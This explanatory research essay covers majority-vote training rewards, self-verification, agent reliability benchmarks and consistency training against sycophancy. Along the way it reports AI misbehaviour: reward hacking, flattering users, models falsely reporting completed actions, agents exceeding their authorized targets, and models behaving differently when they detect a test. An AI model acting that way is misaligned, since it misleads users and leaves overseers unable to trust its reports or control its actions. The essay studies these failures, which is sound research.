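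Wang, Wei and colleagues published the method in March 2022 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had Google's PaLM write out its reasoning 40 times for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier system had reached 55% with a specially trained GPT-3 and a second model of the same size to check its answers, whereas voting needed no additional training. The researchers also tried weighting each attempt by the probability the model assigned it, but the best weighting scored 74.1%, so a new voting scheme would have to improve on a plain count.

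Plain voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. Almost five years ago, Wang and colleagues suggested extending it to free text by measuring whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

Companies now sell products that spend extra computing power on each question. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that accompanies the model), quoted by 4o4-ai in an analysis, describes a "parallel compute setting" in the more expensive Pro version. This presumably means that several attempts run at the same time. The product might then take a vote, or a model might read all the attempts and write a final answer. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that paying customers would also get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra. A reasonable guess is that this version works similarly.

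### Turning the vote into a reward

Forty attempts take about forty times as much computation as one, so an obvious next step is to train the model to give the winning answer on its first try. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab did this in *TTRL*. Their model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each attempt used for training gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. Nobody supplies the correct answers. The paper prints the code for the reward function, which is fewer than twenty lines long.

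Zuo and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% for a single attempt and from 66.4% to 85.2% for a 64-sample vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) singles out the rise in the vote's accuracy as hard to explain.

The model trained on the test questions, though without their answers, so these scores don't compare directly with ordinary exam results. But a model trained on one set of questions also improved on others. On graduate-level science questions, however, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

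The accuracy of the 64-sample vote rose by almost 19 points. This is surprising because training on votes should make the model give its most common answer more often, without turning any wrong majority into a right one. For the earlier question with two answers, if each round of training makes single attempts right as often as the three-way vote was before, a model that starts at 40% falls to 35%, then 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. One that starts at 60% climbs to 97% in the same five rounds.

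Zuo and colleagues offer part of the explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7, and in ten attempts the model answers 3 three times, 7 once, and six other wrong numbers once each. Because 3 wins the vote, the three attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded, and the one that gave 7 wrongly gets zero reward. But the other six attempts are also wrong and get zero reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

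This happened often on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition. Early in training, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. A stronger model may benefit less from this, since wrong answers in Althoubi's tests matched more often with reasoning switched on.

### Why wrong votes cancel out

Lucky hits explain why a wrong vote does limited damage, but not how a model learns the right answer to a question it keeps getting the wrong reward for. Wilson and colleagues argue that the model learns it from the other questions.

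In their runs, each training step draws 256 questions and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The training program then adds the gradients together and updates parameters that all the questions share. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore has little effect by itself, but the wrong votes in a batch can matter if they all push the model the same way.

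To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the correct answers to 256 questions would each push the model one unit in the same direction, for a total of 256 units. The vote is wrong on 100 of the questions, and each wrong vote adds an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about √100 × 5 = 50 units, and the model still moves roughly the right way. If they all point in one direction, they add up to 500 units and outweigh the correct push.

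Wilson and colleagues derive a formula for this. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share on which the vote is wrong. Let s_e be the typical size of an error and s_g that of a correct gradient. Finally, let ρ_e measure how far the errors point the same way as each other, with 0 meaning not at all, and let ρ_g measure the same thing for the correct gradients. If R is the size of the sideways push relative to the correct one, then

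R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

When ρ_e is 0, a larger batch increases only the denominator, so R shrinks towards zero however often the vote is wrong. When ρ_e is above 0, R levels off above zero however large the batch is. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the correct gradients were roughly 30 to 60 times more aligned than the error gradients, which were about as unrelated to each other as gradients from a random reward.

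The researchers then tested the direction of the update on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. From the same set of responses, they calculated the update that votes would produce and the update that correct answers would produce. They compared the two by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

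Two updates from different questions differ even when both use correct answers. Across the models, such pairs had cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. When one update used votes instead, the cosines were nearly as high, between 0.36 and 0.83. After a correction for the noise from sampling questions, the estimated cosine between updates based on votes and updates based on correct answers was within the margin of error of 1 for every model.

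They also damaged the correct answers on purpose. In one version, they flipped rewards at random, marking some right responses wrong and some wrong responses right. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. These are the noise-corrected cosines with the undamaged update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
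|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error, and the random result at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. The difference is still very large. Random flips left the update's direction intact, while the length rule at 30% turned it slightly away from the correct direction. The pattern was the same in all the models.

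How often a model is wrong therefore matters less than whether it is wrong in the same way on many questions. Mistakes in mathematics tend to be specific to the problem. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse where a misconception affects many answers. Sycophancy could be another such case, since a model that gives in to one user's opinion will often give in to another's.

### Correct answers still win

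The two kinds of training can push a model in the same direction at each step without working equally well. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with correct answers, and tested both versions on MATH-500, which hardly overlapped with the training problems. After 20 steps, accuracy on single attempts had risen by about 24 points with votes and 26 with correct answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with correct answers.

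Vote training therefore captured most of the gain in single answers and about a quarter of the gain in the vote itself. Of the 66 hardest problems that the original model's vote got wrong, training corrected 13, about three times as many as chance variation in sampling would produce. Doubling the batch didn't close the gap with training on correct answers. Errors build up from one step to the next slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which may explain part of the gap, though nobody has shown that it does. The runs were also short and used one small model.

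These results make the earlier gain of almost 19 points look less typical. Zuo and colleagues got that gain after training on the test questions, and they trained for longer. With new questions, the vote's accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but the second experiment is closer to what a developer would want from general training.

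Wilson and colleagues also collected six comparisons from other papers in which models were trained on votes but not on the test questions. Training on votes achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from training on correct answers. The lowest figure came from the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. This is only one case, and the scores are approximate readings from a graph, but it gives no reason to expect voting to work better in models as large as the leading commercial ones.

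A developer that has correct answers, or a program that can check answers, has little reason to train on votes. Voting is attractive when neither is available, which is also when mistakes are hardest to notice.

### How vote training collapses

A model can earn the full voting reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. *TTRL* reported that training could collapse under some settings and that gains were smaller on harder questions. A small Qwen model improved by 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 but by only 17 on the hardest.

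*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can win the majority vote among a model's own answers, earn the reward and then take a larger share of the next vote. It proposes checking candidate answers with an outside tool. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a simple majority vote discards any information in the minority answers, even though the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

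In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 14,000 mathematics problems using plain votes, and its score on GSM8K fell from 76.1% to 71.8%. Training on the correct answers raised it to 79.7%. The model trained on votes still improved very slightly on average over eight tests, from 27.3% to 27.8%. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gained on all eight, and its average rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, compared with 53.5% when trained on correct answers. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the model and the data, and many runs avoid it.

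Du and colleagues' remedy is to make a temporary copy of the model that has partly unlearned its most common responses, then look for answers that both the copy and the original give often. This did better than plain voting on average for each of the three models they trained.

Choosing suitable questions also helps. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model 500 problems and had it write more, using majority votes as the reward. They discarded problems on which the majority was too large or too small. With this filter, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on MATH-500 over three rounds. Without it, training led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

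Researchers are still working on the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from November, studies when a vote is stable enough to train on. Researchers in this field have known for at least a year that majority voting can lead models into mistakes, so a safety researcher who announced this now would not be telling them anything new.

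### Self-verification at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published a detailed method for self-verification. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write sound mathematical proofs, since flawed reasoning can still reach a correct final answer. When they prompted their model to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate checking model could easily find flaws.

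Shao and colleagues first trained that checking model, called a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores. But it could still earn reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed, so they trained another model to check whether those faults were real. After they added this model's judgments to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

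The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. If both parts are in the required format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

A model that writes a hopeless proof scores 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

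For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined this with many attempts. The model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

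This is close to one of the properties Demski wants for safety research, that a model should abandon a proof it can't complete instead of hiding the gap. DeepSeek built it to make the model better at mathematics. The training began with experts' scores, so the method is not pure self-agreement. Automatic labels replaced the experts only in the last two rounds, and DeepSeek compared those labels with expert judgment.

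### Self-checking at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about how their models behave than about the training behind it. Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 on hallucination, which means stating invented things as fact. An AI grader with web access found at least one major error in 7.3% of GPT-5's responses, 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's. So OpenAI tracks the problem and has reduced it overall, but the figures don't show whether self-verification caused the drop. A model can also make fewer errors because it knows more or uses search better.

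Anthropic's models seem to check their work more often than they used to. Data Science Dojo describes a test in which models kept notes from one task to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 7% to 33% of its answers, while Claude Fable 5 verified up to 73% in its strongest runs and turned what it learned into rules for later tasks.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model admits its limits more readily than earlier models did. Earlier models often made up the output of software tools they didn't have, while Mythos Preview pointed out that it lacked the tool and suggested another way to proceed. On a test of whether models invent things when they lack the context they need, it scored 93.8%, up from 80.8% for the best earlier model.

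These are the companies' own measurements, and they cover only the situations the companies thought to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". But the measurements do show that if a safety researcher proposes that models should check their answers and admit what they don't know, leading developers already measure and improve both.

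### What a safety paper could still tell developers

A paper about agreement across samples would now tell developers almost nothing new. Voting has been public since 2022 and voting rewards since April 2025. In their August survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as one of several established sources of reward, and warn of correlated errors and of models exploiting the reward. The voting-reward experiments described here used small models, and most came from universities. We can safely infer that the leading developers have tried voting rewards too, because they are so easy to build. We can be much less sure that developers use them in their main training runs, because correct answers work better where they are available.

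Even a paper that only explains why voting fails can help advance capabilities. Wilson and colleagues proposed no new reward, but their results suggest that developers should use fresh and varied questions and take votes from the current version of the model. When the votes came from the original model, the update delivered only 63% of the correct push, compared with 98% when they came from the current one. A developer could use that finding immediately. Publishing warnings about shared errors while withholding better voting schemes therefore only partly separates safety from capabilities.

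Agreement across paraphrases has also been used as a training target. Du and colleagues compared their method with an existing one, Co-Rewarding-I, which rewards agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. With the small Llama model, Co-Rewarding-I averaged 30.6% over the eight tests, against 27.8% for training on plain voting and 31.5% for training on correct answers. It is still hard to ensure that the rephrased question keeps its meaning. Du and colleagues report that the meaning often changes in a similar method, with "catastrophic consequences". A safety paper that solved this problem would be useful to developers, but they already have the basic idea and a commercial reason to work on it themselves.

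For cue invariance, the answer depends on the cue. Developers already work on reducing flattery. Google DeepMind's researchers have published a training method against it, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Another paper on flattery would probably add refinements. OpenAI also watches for models that respond to signs of a test, and its card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade them, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has a remedy. A method that made models behave the same with and without those signs could well be new to developers. It would also do little for their sales, so the capability externality is probably small.

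Self-verification divides in a similar way. A new paper on checking mathematical proofs would come more than a year after DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's method needs people who can tell a good proof from a bad one, but nobody can score a plan for keeping a superintelligence safe with the same confidence. A method that worked without such people would be new, and Demski and Redwood Research would both want it. Developers would want it just as much, because it would let them train models on all the other work that nobody can score reliably. Publishing it would therefore be more likely to speed up AI than publishing another paper on checking proofs.

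Developers would probably learn the most from a paper on logical consistency between beliefs, though the evidence for this is weak. Voting, rephrasing and proof-checking all deal with one question at a time, so none of them requires a model's forecast for a tournament to fit its forecast for the group stage. Developers may train for this without publishing it, and they could start with the extension of voting that Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022, which measures whether two answers contradict each other. The main reason to think they haven't gone far is that few customers ask for it. A researcher with a working method could learn more by testing current models for such contradictions. If a model still makes many of them, its developer either hasn't tried to fix the problem or hasn't succeeded.

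## Whether commercial pressure produces the reliability safety researchers want

Developers know how to make models use voting, rephrasing and self-checks, and their customers have complained about unreliable agents for years. If demand were enough, models' reliability should be improving about as fast as their capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested this in a study released in February 2026 and later revised. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks with no known errors.

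Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed details such as date formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their real success rate. But they got little better at giving the same result across repeated runs or predicting which tasks they would fail. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

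### What the consistency score rewards

The main measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0 and one that succeeds 90% of the time on each scores 0.64, but one that always fails gets a perfect 1.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that adds information beyond accuracy. An agent that always fails the same tasks is also easier to manage than one that fails at random, because a company can give those tasks to a person.

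But the consistency score can fall when an agent improves. Suppose an old agent always completes four of ten tasks and never completes the other six, so its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. If a new agent still always completes the four and completes each of the others half the time, its accuracy rises to 70% but its consistency falls to 0.4, although it does no worse on any task. Some of the slow progress, and some of the larger models' inconsistency, may therefore come from models starting to succeed occasionally at tasks they used to always fail.

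In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give other reasons why they might be wrong. Reliability can improve quickly even if accuracy improves faster, and a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents doing unattended, high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops mattering.

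### Two readings of slow progress

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is "either harder to optimize or not yet the focus of current training pipelines." These two explanations have opposite implications for a safety researcher deciding whether to publish a consistency method.

If developers haven't focused on consistency, the market undersupplies it and outside work could add something. Companies might neglect it even though customers ask for it, because an inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance when a person reviews everything an agent produces. Coding assistants became popular despite this inconsistency. The problem is also hard to see in published scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated 50 tasks from a benchmark, results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Yet no model's average over all the tasks rose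 by more than 0.03, because better and worse runs cancelled out. A buyer who compares average scores wouldn't notice the difference between a steady model and an erratic one.

Some buyers also have good reason to prefer a less consistent model. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A company that can run several attempts and test the code would choose Opus 5.5, while one that needs a single attempt to be right would choose Astra.

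The other possibility is that consistency is hard to achieve and developers already spend heavily on it, in which case one more paper would add little. It may be hard because a model has to try different approaches during training to discover better ones, and rewarding it for doing the same thing every time may discourage this.

In 2026, consistency seems to have risen quickly once a developer worked on it, but stayed low on difficult work despite customer demand. The quick rise fits the view that developers had merely neglected consistency, while the low consistency on difficult work fits the view that it is hard to achieve.

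### Evidence from late 2026

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. Each agent attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the company's records were correct afterward. Another model played the customer and could word its replies differently each time, so the results partly reflect the agents' sensitivity to wording. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

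| Model | Average success | Tasks it always completed | Tasks it never completed | Tasks with the same outcome all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 128 | 45 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 82 | 67 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 231 | 147 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 70 | 222 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 241 | 106 | 68% |

GPT-6 Astra was more than twice as likely as GPT-5.4 to get the same outcome every time it attempted a task, even though its average success rate was lower, so its consistency wasn't just a by-product of accuracy. But customers would want only about half of this increase. Astra succeeded every time on 103 more tasks than GPT-5.4, and it also failed every time on 102 more. Anthropic's models improved on both measures. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 171 more tasks than Opus 4.6 and failed every time on 116 fewer.

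Astra did even better on simple computer work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of Astra on 50 desktop tasks, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. Astra completed 42 tasks in every run, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks in none. Its consistency was about 0.97 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula.

The same model did badly on financial auditing. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Astra passed 44% of single attempts, and the chance of passing twice in a row was 29%. These two figures are enough to estimate the consistency score, because the average of (2p − 1)² equals

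1 − 4 × (average of p) + 4 × (average of p²),

and the average of p² is the chance of passing twice. Astra's score is therefore about 1 − 1.76 + 1.16 = 0.40. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Opus 5.5. Even Opus 5.5 passed all eight of its attempts only 44% of the time, although it passed 69% of single attempts.

How models rank on consistency also depends on the type of work. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where its scores on a typical task had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Astra. But on one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Fable 5.1 was slightly more consistent than Astra. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts was four points higher than the share it completed all three times, compared with six for Astra.

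In some tests, more accurate models also tend to be more consistent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building video games, ranking models by success on single attempts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success on all five attempts. Average success was still about 31 points lower when all five attempts had to work than when only one of the five did.

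By late 2026, developers had made large gains in consistency on structured tasks within a few model generations, so a safety researcher who published a method for such tasks would probably save the field little time. On auditing and difficult engineering, consistency remained poor despite strong demand, which fits a hard problem better than a neglected one. But developers keep their training methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much effort they have put in. An outside method that worked on these tasks could be valuable, and for the same reason it could speed up capabilities.

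### When customers reward flattery

So far, customers and safety researchers have wanted the same thing, and it has been unclear whether developers can supply it. But customers may reward sycophancy. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI described how this happens.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a model update on April 25, 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

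The update combined several changes that had each looked good individually. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and training scores each reply as

(1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval,

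where w is the weight on users' approval. An honest reply gets 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. At w = 0.4 the honest reply wins by 0.80 to 0.72, but at w = 0.6 the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer can end up training a model to flatter without anybody deciding that it should.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

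Customers' ratings had helped cause the sycophancy, but OpenAI reversed the update within days. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat bad behavior as a reason to delay them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

That should help with flattery that users come to resent, but it may not help with flattery they never notice. Someone whose favorite theory gets too kind a review may stay satisfied for years, and so may a research supervisor whose assistant keeps finding support for the supervisor's hypothesis. Business customers have a stronger reason to object, since bad advice costs them money, but the person who rates the answer is often an employee who enjoyed it. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to remove obvious flattery and leave some of the subtler kind, which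 matters more for safety research. Methods of training against sycophancy could help if researchers test them on flattery that users like.

### Failures that buyers rarely see

Customers can only pay for reliability they can observe. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The company can't distinguish this agent from one a hundred times safer, so it has no reason to pay more for the safer one. Much of the damage may also fall on people who aren't customers.

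Average scores don't help either. An agent that behaves properly in 99.99% of runs has a consistency score of 0.9996. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe.

A developer sees far more tasks than any single customer, so it is better placed to find rare failures, and it has a commercial reason to fix those that become public. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised a new test prompted by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI presented this as a reason for customers to delegate more to Astra. Commercial and safety interests coincided here, but only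 after an incident had shown what to test for, which would be too late if the first incident were catastrophic.

Customers may miss even ordinary failures. Li and colleagues found that in 81% of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed the company's records and then finished normally. In one case, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to a program and received an error message, but told the employee it had made the upgrade. A customer who read only the final message would have counted this as a success.

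A model that warned people when it was likely to be wrong would reduce this problem, but current warnings are unreliable. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, agents succeeded in 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of only 32%. People soon ignore a warning that comes with nearly every correct answer. Models can also be inconsistent at spotting problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 flawed problems that a model should refuse to solve. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of them in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third. A buyer who saw only the third run, with its one missed flaw, would not know that the model could miss seven.

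Good results in a trial may also be a poor guide to performance under other conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks and then on versions of the same tasks with added hazards. The scores of the five models that did best on the ordinary versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth on the ordinary tasks to first on the hazardous ones. Most of the additional failures were on tasks that a model could no longer complete in any attempt, so repeating the ordinary test many times wouldn't have revealed them.

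Customers eventually meet such hazards, and their complaints give developers a reason to improve. Developers face much less pressure to make a model behave the same whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass the buyer's trial, published benchmarks and the developer's own checks. The developer would still make the sale, and the customer might never learn that the model behaves differently at other times. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share.

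## How much capability safety-made consistency training adds

Safety researchers have built training methods for cue invariance, which could reduce the subtle flattery and test-dependent behavior that commercial pressure may not remove. Several groups have measured how much these methods add to a model's general ability by giving it ordinary exams before and after training.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

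Most of this work builds on bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Researchers ask the model a plain question and record its reasoning and answer. They then add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as the user's guess, and train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

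*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fault that consistency training is meant to fix. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer. The right answer was high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but the question ended with a claim that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The model recalled a relevant medical study and identified the supplements as the likely answer, but then picked saturated fat because of the expert.

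To train on a question like this, a researcher would delete the line about the expert and record the model's answer, presumably the supplements. With the line restored, the model might give that answer with a probability of only 0.2. Training then reduces

−log p(recorded response | question with the cue),

which is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The full loss, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets it out, adds this up over every altered version of the question.

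Like other consistency training, this method doesn't use correct answers. So at best it should make the model as accurate under pressure as it already was without pressure, which is the main reason to expect it to add little capability.

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that it wouldn't forget how to follow them. The cue pointed to a random answer, sometimes the right one, because a model that learned to reject every suggestion would be just as biased. A user's wrong suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose that answer before training, and 3 points more likely afterward. The average effect of eight cues that weren't in the training data fell from 43 points to 27.

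They also ran the kind of control that Hendrycks's rule requires, a second copy trained on the same amount of text but without cues. On plain questions, the original model scored 62.9%, the copy trained to ignore cues 61.5% and the control 61.1%. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy slightly, and the consistency method added no measurable accuracy over the control. The consistency-trained copy scored 8.41 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 8.35 for the original. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so it may have learned to ignore users slightly too often.

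The training also didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases. When Chua and colleagues reworded each question ten ways, answers from both the trained model and the control varied slightly more than before. A developer who copied this method to reduce flattery wouldn't have got the more consistent answers to reworded requests that customers also want.

### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues tested this method on newer models and added a version that works on a model's internal states. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce the same activations with the cue as it did without it. The loss is the average, over all layers l and all matching tokens t, of

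‖ h(t, l, question with cue) − h₀(t, l, plain question) ‖².

Here h is the activations of the model in training, and h₀ is those of the original model, which stay fixed. The squared double bars mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding the squares. If each list had only two numbers, and the cue changed them from 3 and 1 to 5 and 2, the loss would be 4 + 1 = 5.

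Irpan and colleagues compared only the text that both prompts share at the end, because the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the plain question. Training on all positions had made the model's behavior unstable. This version of the training uses no responses, so it gives the model even less information about right answers than the first version does.

Before training any model this way, the researchers copied the plain question's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the question with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

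### What happened to exam scores

Irpan and colleagues trained four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then a frontier model. They tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with and without a user suggesting a wrong answer. In the table, "resisted" is the percentage of questions on which the model didn't choose the suggested answer, and "MMLU" is accuracy on the exam without suggestions.

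| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, bias-augmented | Resisted, activation | MMLU, before | MMLU, bias-augmented | MMLU, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

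Averaged over all five models, scores on the plain exam rose 0.4 points after bias-augmented training and fell 0.3 points after activation training. The two models with 27 billion parameters gained 1.8 and 0.9 points after bias-augmented training. Irpan and colleagues describe these gains as about two standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the strongest of the five and had the least sycophancy to remove, lost 1.2 points with one method and 2.5 with the other.

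Irpan and colleagues suggest two reasons why scores might rise. Learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help a model focus on the relevant ones, or the training may simply prepare it for multiple-choice questions. Only better focus would be a general improvement. Unlike Chua and colleagues, they didn't compare their model with a copy trained for equally long on plain questions, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

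The exam scores changed much more when another model had written the training data. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written years earlier, its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. A developer that would otherwise have reused that old data would avoid losing more than 20 points by switching to the model's own responses, but the model already had those points before it was trained against sycophancy.

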